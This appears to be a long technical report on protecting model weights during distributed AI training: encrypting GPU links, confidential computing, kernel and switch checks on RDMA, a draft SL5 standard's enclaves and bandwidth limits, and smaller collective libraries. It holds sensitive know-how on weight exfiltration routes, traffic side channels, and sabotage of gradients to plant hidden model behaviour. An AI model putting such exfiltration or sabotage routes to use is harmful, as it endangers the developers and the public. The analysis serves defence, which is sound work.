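PyTorch collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce on each bucket as soon as it is full, so that communication overlaps with the rest of the backward pass. Lee, Wang and colleagues counted five all-reduces per iteration for ResNet-50, an image model, and 142 for GPT-2-XL, a language model. With four GPUs, this gives 60 operations for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL.

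They tested six models with ordinary data parallelism. The table shows how many times longer an iteration took with encryption than without.

| | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 3.29 | Not given |
| Average of the six models | Not given | 8.68 | 16 |
| GPT-2-XL | Not given | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2-XL with larger buckets | 1.62 | 3.03 | Not given |

The average of 8.68 is presumably a geometric mean. Two models took more than 40 times longer, including GPT-2-Large at 42.36 times on four GPUs, so an arithmetic mean would be at least 16.

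Larger buckets helped because they reduced the number of transfers. In the default setting, GPT-2-XL needed 145 transfers of 44 MB in this test. With buckets of about 430 MB it needed only nine. Each took 1.6 times as long to secure, but the total time spent on cryptography fell by 90%. Doubling the bucket size from there saved only one more transfer and made each one much slower. Lee, Wang and colleagues write that larger buckets made encrypted training on four GPUs 7.31 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A speedup of that size would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 41.6 to about 5.7, rather than 3.03.

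### How far the measured slowdown applies

Lee, Wang and colleagues emulated the link encryption with programs that ran AES-GCM on the GPU's general computing units, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. The emulation differed from a real H100 in confidential mode by up to 16% for the image models and by 1.3% on average for the language models. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it checked the transfers between CPU and GPU and could not check encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

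The emulation also added a large fixed delay to each operation. Securing a bucket nearly ten times larger took only 60% longer, so most of the time did not depend on the amount of data. The number of operations rises with n, but the amount of data each GPU encrypts grows much more slowly. In a ring of two, each GPU encrypts as much data as its gradients take up. With four GPUs it encrypts 1.5 times as much, and with eight 1.75 times. The steep rise from four to eight GPUs therefore reflects the fixed delay. Hardware that encrypted data as it passed through, with a negligible delay per step, would not show this rise.

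The GPT-2 models were also an unfavourable case because their batch size of one example per GPU left very little computation for each exchange of gradients. In sharded data parallelism, where GPT-2-XL needed only five collective operations per iteration, encryption on two GPUs lengthened the iteration by 21%. Sharding is also closer to how companies train large models. A tree-shaped all-reduce did worse than the ring, with running times 1.81 times as long on average, because GPUs in the middle of the tree must decrypt data from two others before passing anything on.

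Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's mode for confidential work on eight H100 GPUs, is designed on the assumption that NVLink is secure and leaves it unencrypted, so no operator of H100 machines would have encountered the 41.6-fold slowdown. The mode is fast because it does not protect against someone who taps the NVLink connections inside the server.

### NVLink encryption in Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100, has encryption hardware in its NVLink connections. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at or near the speed of the link. The feature became available later than the hardware. At first, a user who started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption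 under NVIDIA's 590 driver.

VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including all of NVLink. According to the same article, each GPU has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth in the Blackwell GB300 system and 3.6 TB/s in Rubin. Encrypting and decrypting that traffic in software, at 4 GB/s per core, would take 450 cores for every Blackwell GPU, so only dedicated hardware is realistic.

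Neither the forum thread nor VentureBeat gives a measurement, and the user who confirmed that the feature worked did not report its speed. The claim is still plausible, because AES is simple to build into a chip, and Heer and colleagues kept up with a 100-gigabit link on reprogrammable hardware, which is slower than a purpose-built chip. A fair test would run the same training job on the same Blackwell machine with encryption on and off. Until someone publishes one, the slowdown from confidential training inside a current server is unknown, but the emulated figures are probably far too high.

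### Confidential training across machines

Jobs that extend beyond one server or rack also need the network, where GPUDirect RDMA conflicts with the GPU TEE. The network card lies outside the protected area, so it cannot read the weights directly. Lee, Wang and colleagues write that when a job spans several machines, the data instead passes through the CPU's TEE. They expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck, but they did not measure this.

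The sending GPU encrypts the data for its CPU, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the other machine. The receiving CPU also decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for its own GPU. Each CPU therefore processes every byte twice. With eight 400-gigabit links running at full speed in both directions, each machine would have to encrypt and decrypt about 1,600 GB/s, which would take 400 CPU cores at 4 GB/s each.

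Hardware could avoid this detour in two ways. AMD and Intel have proposed Trusted I/O, a set of PCIe features that let a confidential virtual machine verify a device, admit it to the protected area and exchange encrypted data with it at high speed. Lee, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no GPU TEE supported it yet. If the network card joined the protected area, it could read GPU memory directly again, but its firmware would again be part of the trusted computing base.

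Alternatively, the GPUs at both ends could share a key, and the network card would carry data that it could not read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this principle for transfers into a single accelerator, where only the accelerator has the key and the host forwards encrypted data. Between machines, the same principle would leave the network card, its firmware and the CPU unable to reveal the weights. This design is more attractive for security, but it would need either encryption hardware in the GPU's path to the network or some of the GPU's general computing capacity.

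The evidence indicates that GPUDirect RDMA does not work across machines on the H100 in confidential mode. Whether it does on Blackwell and Rubin is unclear, because the claims about them concern NVLink and the connections inside a rack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the security of NVLink and InfiniBand, and training as a whole, from their scope.

### What stays exposed

An intruder who takes over one machine in an ordinary job still gets the decrypted data and the keys. Authenticated encryption makes such a takeover harder, because a machine without a key can no longer inject packets into a connection. But it does not fix the flaws in the kernel's verbs code, and it adds new code that handles packets before the card has authenticated them.

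Encrypted traffic still reveals its size and timing. Suppose an observer on the network counts N = 1,024 GPUs and sees each send just under 32 GB per step. If the job uses ring all-reduce, dividing by 2(N − 1)/N gives 16 GB of gradients, which at 2 bytes each means a model with about 8 billion parameters. The length and number of steps would then help the observer estimate how much computing power went into the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amounts sent to each machine may show which experts are busy. Operators can hide these patterns by sending dummy data, but this uses bandwidth that training needs. sRDMA also leaves the basic InfiniBand header readable, though authenticated, whereas IPsec encrypts it.

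Network switches that sum gradients have to read them, so an operator who wants end-to-end encryption between GPUs must either stop summing in the switches or give the switches the keys. The same applies to NVLink switches that add numbers for the GPUs.

The collective library stays inside the protected area. In a confidential virtual machine, NCCL runs next to PyTorch and the GPU driver, with access to the same weights as before. A TEE can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. This would reveal a swapped plugin file if the attestation covers that file and someone checks it, but it would not reveal a flaw in the genuine NCCL release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that, for models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND wants the code in the TEE to be specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit would have to include NCCL's 37,122 lines and everything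 else that the virtual machine loads.

A TEE can help an intruder who is already inside it. To keep out a malicious host, it hides memory from the host's operating system and disables debugging. If an attacker exploits a flaw in NCCL to run code inside the TEE, the host's monitoring software cannot inspect that code. To detect the theft of model weights, the operator would have to monitor the virtual machine from within, where the attacker may be able to interfere, or monitor the network, where the stolen weights may be encrypted.

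## Limiting what the communication stack can reach, 2017 to 2026

Even with encryption between machines, NCCL and the network drivers still run on the machines that hold the weights. An operator who doesn't trust this code can limit what it does. Software on the host can check a program's transfers before the network card sends them, switches can check packets on the way, and hardware at the edge of the cluster can restrict how much data leaves it.

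### Returning the kernel to every transfer

*LITE* (Tsai and Zhang, 2017) added a layer to the Linux kernel that carries out RDMA transfers for programs, so a program never gives work to the network card itself. This also lets programs share connections. *KRCore* (2022) explains that programs can't share ordinary RDMA connections, because each program has its own driver data and its own resources on the card, but they can share connections that belong to the kernel.

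*Storm* (2019), which describes a competing system for small data items, reports speeds up to 17.1 times those of an improved version of LITE. It attributes the difference to kernel overheads and the sharing of work between kernel threads and program threads. LITE was also a research prototype. If one machine leaves a LITE cluster, all the others have to leave too and rebuild it. This would be a serious drawback in a large training job, where machines fail often.

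The LITE test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from entering the kernel. *CoRD* (Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of each technique that makes RDMA fast by removing one at a time from a standard benchmark on a 100-gigabit link.

| Technique removed | How the researchers removed it | Effect on small messages | Effect on large messages |
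|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-copy | They copied each message once more | Much lower throughput | Much lower throughput, and up to 140 µs of extra delay per MiB |
| Polling (checking repeatedly for finished transfers) | The program waited for an interrupt instead | Much lower throughput and a longer delay | The same extra delay, with little effect on throughput |
| Kernel bypass | They added a trivial system call | Much lower throughput and slightly more delay | The same slight delay, with little effect on throughput |

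Kernel bypass contributed least to performance, so CoRD keeps zero-copy and polling but sends every operation through the network card's kernel driver. This took about 250 new or changed lines in the kernel driver and 20 in the verbs library's driver. Programs still use the same verbs interface.

With 32 KiB messages, CoRD sent about 370,000 a second and lost 1% of the bandwidth. NCCL's largest chunks are 512 KiB, so a 400-gigabit link carries only about 95,000 of them a second. If NCCL made four calls to the network card for each chunk, it would make about 380,000 calls a second, close to what the CoRD prototype handled on a four-core desktop processor. This comparison is rough because NCCL would also call the kernel each time it checked for finished transfers, but it supports the earlier estimate that a kernel check adds acceptable overhead to bulk gradient traffic.

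Planeta and colleagues also ran a set of scientific programs with 128 to 240 processes on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. CoRD added almost nothing to the programs' running time, but they took up to twice as long when the same traffic went through the kernel's ordinary network code. The programs ran on CPUs, and nobody appears to have published a test of CoRD with NCCL. The researchers also turned off a slow kernel defence against the Meltdown attack, which recent processors don't need.

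These results are for a kernel that enforces no security rules. CoRD lets the kernel apply such rules, but Planeta and colleagues did not write any or measure their overhead. They expect the rules to be simple and never to make a transfer wait.

CoRD's check applies only on the machine that starts a transfer. When the researchers enabled CoRD on only the machine being read from, the reads took no longer, because that machine's processor took no part in them. An intruder who controls the kernel on the requesting machine can therefore read other machines' memory. CoRD is also incompatible with the direct path of GPU-Initiated Networking, so the operator would have to use the proxy path.

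### Checking connections instead of transfers

FreeFlow, a research system from 2019, uses an ordinary program as the mediator. Each host runs a software router that holds the real connections, and the verbs library in each container passes its requests to that router. The container and the router share memory, which avoids copying the data. The router can block or slow down individual transfers, and a customer's container never controls the network card.

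MasQ (2020) does less for each transfer. Software outside the customer's virtual machine checks whether two machines may connect, and can end the connection if the rules change. Once they are connected, the virtual machine uses the card directly. *SocksDirect* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2019) similarly uses a trusted background program to handle connections and access control, and the data then goes directly between processes. The paper reports 7 to 20 times the message throughput of Linux's ordinary sockets.

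| Design | What handles each transfer | What it can refuse | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITE and CoRD | The kernel | Each transfer that a local program starts | The kernel and the card |
| FreeFlow | A router program on the host | Each transfer that a container starts | The router, the kernel and the card |
| MasQ and SocksDirect | Only the program and the card | New connections | The connection checker, the kernel and the card |

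Checking only connections adds almost no overhead once a training job is running, but it gives little protection inside the job, because an intruder who takes over one machine also gains its connections.

### Running the collective library as a separate service

In these designs, NCCL would remain in the training process. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MCCS*, moved the collective operations into a service that a cloud provider runs on each host. The training program loads only a small library, which works as follows:

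1. The program asks the service for GPU memory. The service allocates it and returns a handle that lets both processes use it.
2. To start an all-reduce, the program sends the service the number of the allocation and a position within it.
3. The service checks that the data lies inside a valid allocation.
4. It waits until the GPU has finished the calculations that produce the data, then runs the all-reduce with its own GPU code and network connections.
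5. It signals the program when the result is ready.

Wu and colleagues wanted to let the provider choose routes and share bandwidth between customers, but the design also has security advantages. The training program no longer needs access to the network card, so an intruder in that program can't attack the kernel's RDMA code through it. The program can also keep data in private GPU memory, which other processes normally can't access, and allocate only its communication buffers through the service. A flaw in the collective code would then expose only those buffers. In sharded data parallelism, however, all the parameters eventually pass through them.

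The service is a valuable target because it can use every GPU and network card on the host, so an intruder who took it over could reach the communication buffers of all the jobs there. The service has about 13,500 lines of Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but it also uses GPU code adapted from NCCL 2.17.1. It supports only ring all-reduce and all-gather.

MCCS adds 50 to 80 µs to each operation, mostly for messages between the program, the service and the service's internal parts. If an operation takes time t without the service, and the service adds a fixed delay d, the share of bandwidth lost is

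d / (t + d).

Wu and colleagues tested four machines, each using one GPU and a 50-gigabit share of a network card. The table compares this formula with the losses they measured relative to NCCL using the same ring. It sets t to the shortest time in which the link could carry the data.

| Operation | Time on the link | Loss expected from 50 to 80 µs | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-gather, 512 KB | 63 µs | 44 to 56% | 63% |
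| All-reduce, 512 KB | 126 µs | 28 to 39% | 51% |
| All-gather, 8 MB | 1.0 ms | 5 to 7% | 9.7% |
| All-reduce, 8 MB | 2.0 ms | 2 to 4% | 0.75% |

The formula explains why a mediator slows large transfers only slightly but small ones substantially, though the 512 KB results imply an actual delay of over 100 µs. A fixed delay also wastes a larger share of the bandwidth on faster links. At 400 gigabits per second, the 8 MB all-gather would take only 126 µs, and the service would waste 28 to 39% of the bandwidth. The data would have to be eight times as large to bring the loss back to 5 to 7%.

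Gradient exchanges can be that large. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, the exchange takes 0.64 seconds. If PyTorch divides the 16 GB of gradients into 430 MB buckets, a delay of 80 µs for each of the roughly 37 operations adds 3 milliseconds, or 0.5%. With 44 MB buckets, the delays add 29 milliseconds, or 4.5%, some of which may overlap with computation. For the small exchanges in a mixture-of-experts model, 80 µs is several times as long as the network round trip.

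MCCS was nevertheless faster than NCCL overall. On eight GPUs, it averaged 2.4 times NCCL's speed for operations of 8 to 512 MB because it used the network's layout to choose better rings and routes. An AI company that runs its own cluster could make many of the same choices with NCCL, so it would gain less from MCCS. The tests used small machines without NVLink, and the training workloads were recordings of communication patterns, not real training.

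### Checks in the switches

A host-based mediator fails if an attacker takes over the host. Bedrock, a system by Xing and colleagues, puts the checks in programmable switches, which the attacker would have to take over separately. Bedrock needs no changes to network cards, operating systems or RDMA libraries.

Bedrock detects forged senders by storing which switch port each network address belongs to. The switch drops any packet that arrives through the wrong port. This works even if the attacker has administrator rights on a machine, because the attacker can't change which port the machine is plugged into.

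Processes on the same machine share a port, so Bedrock tells them apart by recording which process owns each queue pair. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for adding small programs to a running kernel. When a process sets up a connection, the eBPF program replaces the receiver's queue pair number with the sender's own. The last switch before the receiver uses the sender's number to look up and restore the correct receiver's number, so a process can't reach a connection that belongs to another. This part of the defence depends on the host's kernel.

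Changing the number makes the packet's InfiniBand checksum wrong, and the switch can't easily recalculate it, so Xing and colleagues turned the checksum off. They argue that Ethernet has its own, but that checksum protects each cable separately, so data damaged inside a switch could go unnoticed, which is a real disadvantage in a long training run.

Bedrock can also enforce access rules, each covering a range of memory addresses, a group of queue pairs and an operation such as reading or writing. The switch has little of the special memory needed to compare ranges, and the rules took up to 69% of it in the prototype, even after compression. Bedrock also counts how many different remote keys each machine has tried and blocks a machine that tries too many, which makes key guessing much harder. It can log each request for memory, but not every data packet, on a separate server. These logs include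 reads, which the receiving machine's kernel can't record.

The measured overhead was low. Requests of 16 to 4,096 bytes took 3.2% longer on average, and throughput fell by 1.0%. Setting up a queue pair took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. A mediator on the host adds the most overhead to small requests like these. The switch avoids that overhead because its hardware processes every packet in nearly constant time. On a programmable network card, some of the same checks reduced throughput by up to 53%.

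Xing and colleagues tested Bedrock on machines with 25-gigabit cards, but a training cluster would need programmable switches for 400-gigabit links. They also assume the whole network is trustworthy, so Bedrock offers no protection against an attacker who has taken over a switch.

A switch in a training cluster could drop every RDMA read request between training machines without affecting NCCL, because NCCL's built-in InfiniBand transport uses only RDMA writes between machines. An intruder on one machine could then no longer copy memory from the others by RDMA reads, but would still receive whatever the job normally sends there. The operator would have to make exceptions for storage or other libraries that use reads.

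Switch rules conflict with encryption. If IPsec hides the RDMA header, the switch can't read the memory address or the operation. If the sender only authenticates the header, the switch can read it but can't change the queue pair number. Unless the switch has the keys, an operator who encrypts traffic between machines keeps Bedrock's check of network addresses against switch ports but loses most of its other protections.

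### Partitions and separate networks

On InfiniBand, operators already have a coarser limit that doesn't slow traffic, because network cards check the partition key of every packet anyway. An operator can give each job its own partition, so that an intruder in a small experiment can't send packets to the main training run. Storage servers can be full members of a shared partition and training machines limited members, so that each training machine can reach the storage but not other training machines through that partition.

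The operator has to trust the subnet manager and the firmware of any card that enforces the partition keys. Having the switches enforce the keys as well is safer. Partitions don't protect the machines of one job from each other, because those machines must all be able to communicate. A physically separate training network is simpler than partitions or their RoCE substitutes and doesn't depend on anyone configuring rules correctly, but it needs its own switches and cables.

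The network card could also enforce the limit. In *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small processor with an open design that outsiders can audit. One version replaces the accelerator's network card, so that all data between the accelerator and the network passes through it. Their main aim is to let AI developers prove what they have trained, but such a card could also enforce transfer rules, with code that people can inspect in place of closed firmware. The processor is still only a proposal, and they give no measured speed.

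### What the draft SL5 standard requires

In version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (March 2026), Thiergart and colleagues put the most important limit around the whole cluster. They call it a preliminary draft that will need significant refinement. They concentrate on measures that companies must plan years ahead, aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

The draft describes an outer area, called the SL5 Network, that has no connection to any external network. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, including training systems. An enclave has only the software it needs and can run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single facility.

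Training takes place inside the enclave, so the enclave must also contain a collective communication library. The draft doesn't name NCCL or set a maximum size for the software. An assessor could read "only the minimum necessary" as allowing the standard NCCL release or as requiring a much smaller library.

The draft also requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send to each other over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink, and to encrypt data before the host can access it. If this also applied to transfers through a network card, the card's firmware and drivers would handle only encrypted data, and the weights would stay secret even if an attacker controlled both. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators don't meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU.

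Signed code could still leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that the company has authorised individually. Collective libraries offer suitable operations because they gather data from many GPUs and send it elsewhere. One remedy they suggest is to allow only larger, fixed GPU programs that reviewers have checked as a whole, but this complicates software development.

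### How a bandwidth limit works

Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If the limit is R bits per second, at most R × t bits can leave in t seconds, whatever software is running inside. This holds even if NCCL, a driver or the network card's firmware has a flaw. The hardware must be the only way out and must ignore commands from inside the enclave, but it doesn't have to recognise weights or detect an attack.

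The draft gives no number for the limit. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 2 bytes each. An attacker inside could first compress them to 4 bits each, losing some quality, and would then have to send only 0.5 TB.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s, one training link | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
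| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kb/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

These times assume that the attacker uses the whole limit without anyone noticing. For the theft of the compressed model to take two years, the limit must be about 63 kb/s. At four bytes per token, that allows about 2,000 tokens of text per second, or 40 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. This is very little for a company that uses thousands of agents for research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending only final results out of the enclave, without the model's intermediate reasoning, and moving systems that need a lot of data into it.

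A limit this low is impractical for a model that serves the public from inside the enclave. The draft is mainly for companies that use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. If a company also runs a copy of the model on ordinary servers for its customers, the enclave doesn't protect that copy.

### Whether guarding the boundary is enough

The main argument for accepting the communication stack and guarding its boundary is that nobody has to find every flaw in the stack. A state may hold zero-days in the kernel, the firmware and NCCL at once, and a limit on outgoing results works against all of them. Training keeps its full speed because the limit doesn't apply to the gradients inside. The boundary hardware handles a slow connection and can be simple enough to review thoroughly. Engineers designed RDMA for confined, single-tenant clusters, according to Tsai's *Building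 Fast, Scalable, Low-Cost, and Safe RDMA Systems in Datacenters*, and an enclave recreates that setting.

This is a strong argument about the theft of large models. It is much weaker for other kinds of attack:

- Sabotage needs no outbound data. A malicious collective library could alter gradients to weaken the model or give it a hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the model's integrity and availability as well as its secrecy, and the bandwidth limit contributes nothing to either.
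- Updates carry code into the enclave. A signature shows that the company approved an NCCL release, but the release may still contain a flaw or a deliberate change that testing missed. Such code could act at a set time, without instructions from outside.
- Insiders can avoid the network altogether. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and the draft itself requires staff to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. It also requires a second person to be present in sensitive areas, but two people can work together, and someone has to maintain the limiter.
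- Small secrets get through quickly. At 63 kb/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes 4 milliseconds and 10 MB of research code takes 21 minutes. A stolen key could be enough to read the weights on an encrypted drive. The draft concedes that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave.

The air gap around the SL5 Network makes secrets harder to steal, because an attacker who gets data out of an enclave must still get it out of the outer network. The air gap doesn't protect against sabotage, so a company also has to examine code before it enters the enclave and limit what one compromised machine can do to the others. Kernel checks, a separate collective service and switch rules are therefore still useful inside a guarded enclave, although none of them can detect a false gradient. A smaller stack would also leave less code to review with each update.

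### Training across several sites

The boundary causes the most difficulty for companies that train one model at several sites. The draft allows sites in the SL5 Network to communicate through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. But it prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities, and any data above the bandwidth limit has to be carried on drives.

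Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this ban is necessary. They ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices. They recognise that the current ban may make training across sites infeasible, and offer a speculative alternative in which sites train separately by reinforcement learning and exchange gradients on drives once a day. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges instead of one.

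## Smaller libraries and training that communicates less, 2020 to 2026

Encryption, kernel checks and guarded enclaves do not shrink the communication stack. Engineers could instead write a smaller library for the same exchanges, or change the training method so that machines exchange data less often.

### A minimal library for one cluster

Suppose an operator owns 1,024 GPUs in 128 identical machines, connected by a single type of InfiniBand card, and uses them to train one model with sharded data parallelism. The library needs an all-gather for the parameters and a reduce-scatter for the gradients, and it can combine the two to make an all-reduce. The hardware layout never changes, so the operator can describe it in a file. The library must also detect a failed machine, through a timeout or an error from the network card, and stop the job.

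This operator could drop much of NCCL, but a larger or more varied cluster would need most of it again.

| NCCL feature | What the minimal library does instead | When the feature becomes necessary again |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of the hardware layout | Reads a fixed file | Spare machines replace failed ones, or the cluster spreads over several buildings |
| Several algorithms | Uses one ring | The ring becomes too long |
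| Three protocols | Uses Simple only | Small messages matter, as in mixture-of-experts models |
| Plugins and bulk transfer over TCP | Supports one network card | The operator buys a different card |
| Environment variables and configuration files | Fixes the settings when the library is built | A new model needs different tuning |
| Adding and removing group members | Restarts the job | Failures become frequent |
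| Monitoring service | Logs the first error on each machine | Nobody can find the faulty machine by hand |

The choice of algorithm is already a problem at 1,024 GPUs. A ring of that size takes 2,046 rounds, which add 12 milliseconds of delay at the Simple protocol's 6 µs per hop. Sending the gradients in 37 buckets, as in the earlier example, raises the delay to about 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds for moving the data. This estimate is high because hops inside a machine are faster and buckets can overlap. A hierarchical method, which first combines the data within each machine, would need only 254 rounds between machines, but it takes more code.

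Failures matter more as the job grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average time between failures in a cluster by dividing the average for one chip by the number of chips. The table uses the paper's deliberately harsh assumption of one failure per chip per year. The start-up times for NCCL and Meta's NCCLX come from Red Hat.

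| GPUs | Time between failures | Start-up with NCCL | Share of that time | Start-up with NCCLX | Share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66 minutes | 14.5 s | 0.4% | 3.97 s | 0.1% |
| 32,000 | 16 minutes | 55.7 s | 5.7% | 11.9 s | 1.2% |
| 96,000 | 5.5 minutes | 265 s | 81% | 24 s | 7.3% |

These shares leave out the time to reload a checkpoint and repeat lost steps. A library that stops and restarts the job would be adequate with 8,000 GPUs but not with 96,000, even with the faster start-up. At the larger size, the operator would want a way to continue without the failed machine. Meta found that distance adds to the difficulty. Red Hat puts the delay between racks at about 7 times the delay within a rack, and the delay between zones at about 15 times.

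MCCS, the separate collective service described earlier, gives a rough idea of how small such a library could be. Its Rust code has 36% as many lines as NCCL. That count includes code for serving several customers at once, which a single job doesn't need, but leaves out the GPU code adapted from NCCL.

A minimal library would remove some ways in for an attacker, such as the plugin file and the variable that selects it, but it would still use the same verbs library, kernel driver and card firmware as NCCL. NCCL is one of the smaller layers, with about a fifth as many lines as rdma-core, so replacing it alone would leave most of the stack unchanged. On a fixed cluster, the operator can also build rdma-core for one card and block unused kernel modules, though the firmware would stay the same.

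### MSCCL++ and its small set of operations

Microsoft's MSCCL++ is a working library built on a few simple operations. In *MSCCL++*, Hwang, Jangda and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of channel between GPUs. A port channel hands the transfer to a copy engine or a network card. A memory channel lets GPU threads write directly into another GPU's memory. A switch channel uses an NVLink switch to add numbers or send copies to several GPUs.

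Between machines, a port channel over InfiniBand works as follows:

1. The sending GPU calls "put", which places a request in a queue that a CPU thread reads.
2. The CPU thread posts an RDMA write with the ordinary verbs call, and the network card sends the data straight from the program's buffer.
3. The GPU calls "signal", and the CPU thread has the card add one to a counter in the receiving GPU's memory.
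4. The receiving GPU has called "wait", which reads the counter until it reaches the expected value.
5. Before reusing its buffer, the sending GPU calls "flush". The CPU thread then polls the completion queue until the earlier requests have finished.

Programmers can build any collective operation from these calls. MSCCL++ adds a small Python-based language for describing algorithms. It also adds a top layer with the same functions as NCCL, so programs that use NCCL can switch without changes.

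On H100 machines, a port channel reached the same 48.94 GB/s over InfiniBand as a standard RDMA test program. Its delay was 4.89 µs, compared with 3.76 µs for the test program. Hwang and colleagues then compared whole collective operations against NCCL 2.26.2, after tuning NCCL's settings for each message size.

| Operation and hardware | Best speedup, messages up to 1 MB | Best speedup, larger messages |
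|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, A100 GPUs | 4.2 times | 1.8 times |
| All-gather, A100 GPUs | 5.4 times | 1.8 times |
| All-reduce, one machine with 8 H100 GPUs | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

The developers of MSCCL++ ran these tests themselves, on at most four machines. They chose workloads that involve running trained models and left training to future work. The results show that a library can be fast without resembling NCCL, but they are not evidence of how MSCCL++ would behave in a gradient exchange among thousands of GPUs.

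Hwang and colleagues also got much of the speed by writing several algorithms and using the fastest for each message size and machine. For very small messages, every GPU sends all its data to every other GPU and each does the whole sum itself, which wastes bandwidth but needs only one phase. For large messages across machines, a hierarchical method was best. On H100 machines, the switch channel gave up to 56% more bandwidth than a comparable memory channel, so a library without it could get up to 36% less bandwidth inside the machine. Once the switch channel is in place, the all-reduce that uses it takes only 15 lines of Python.

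DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, normally lets the GPU give work to the network card directly. Hwang and colleagues replaced this with port channels, which go through a CPU thread, and found no noticeable difference in speed in DeepEP's own benchmark on 16 H100 GPUs. At this scale, an operator can keep each transfer visible to the CPU without a noticeable loss of speed, but an all-to-all among hundreds of GPUs would put more load on the CPU thread.

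Hwang and colleagues report that adding support for AMD's MI300X GPU changed 1,307 lines in MSCCL++ and 35,480 in RCCL. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer would read the first change in a day and the second in more than four working weeks. They don't give the total size of MSCCL++.

AMD has since adopted MSCCL++ in RCCL as the default for its current and future hardware. RCCL also keeps the code it inherited from NCCL, so users now have both, and adopting the compact library will not make the stack smaller unless the older code is removed.

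MSCCL++ still depends on the verbs library, the GPU driver and the card's firmware. Like Meta's library, it gives other machines access to the program's memory.

### Why frameworks add layers

PyTorch's developers are adding a layer above the collective library. This layer, torchcomms, is an experimental interface that can use NCCL, NCCLX, RCCL or Gloo, a library mostly for exchanging data between CPUs. The developers describe torchcomms as a lightweight wrapper, but it came with the source code of NCCLX and of CTran, Meta's transport, which has its own code for NVLink, InfiniBand, RoCE and TCP.

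A minimal library would leave out most of the features that Meta built into NCCLX. Meta uses NCCLX for all its generative AI services, so these features meet real needs of an operator at that scale, but they are weaker evidence of what a company with 8,000 GPUs needs.

Some of the new functions widen access to memory. One set lets a program open a buffer that the other members of its group can read and write at any time. Another lets programs issue RDMA writes directly, once they have registered memory and exchanged handles. Suppliers can also distribute their own communication libraries as ordinary Python packages, and an attacker who tampers with one of these packages could get into the training process.

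torchcomms could nevertheless make a small library easier to adopt. The author of a minimal library would have to implement one published interface and would not need to modify PyTorch. PyTorch's older interface, c10d, carries what its developers call significant technical debt, and they plan to retire the part that connects it to libraries such as NCCL. Until then, both layers exist side by side. In July 2026 Red Hat found that programs could already reach torchcomms through the old interface with NCCL, but the same route failed with NCCLX.

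An extra path is worth adding only if it saves enough to justify its code. He and colleagues estimate that Zero-SM NCCL could save up to $2.6 million in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, at on-demand cloud prices. Another option is to give NCCL's older method fewer of the GPU's computing units. With 4 to 8 thread blocks, that method disturbed the model's calculations less than Zero-SM NCCL did, but its all-gather was 3.2 to 5.6 times slower. A company that saved $2.6 million on a job could pay several people for a year to review the added code and still save money. Many jobs would save far less, and for those the simpler library is the better choice.

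### Google's TPUs

Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. Each TPU in a group called a pod has direct links to its neighbours, and Google's XLA compiler works out the collective operations when it compiles the model for the chips. A training job inside a pod needs neither NCCL nor RDMA verbs. Google has trained large models this way for years, which is strong evidence that chips can exchange the data training requires without NVIDIA's or AMD's methods.

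Like the minimal library, this design leaves less to detect and decide at run time, because the links form a regular pattern that is known at compile time. But operators can't get this simplicity through a software update, because it comes with Google's chips and links.

It is also unclear whether TPUs require less trusted code. Google publishes the source of XLA but ships libtpu, the library that jobs use to access the chips, only in compiled form, so outsiders can't count its lines as they can NCCL's. The chips' firmware is closed too. Large jobs need additional software to coordinate them. In experiments by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a Google system called Pathways allocates the chips and controls the flow of data between all parts of the job. TPUs therefore replace the usual stack with one that outsiders can inspect even less.

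### How DiLoCo works

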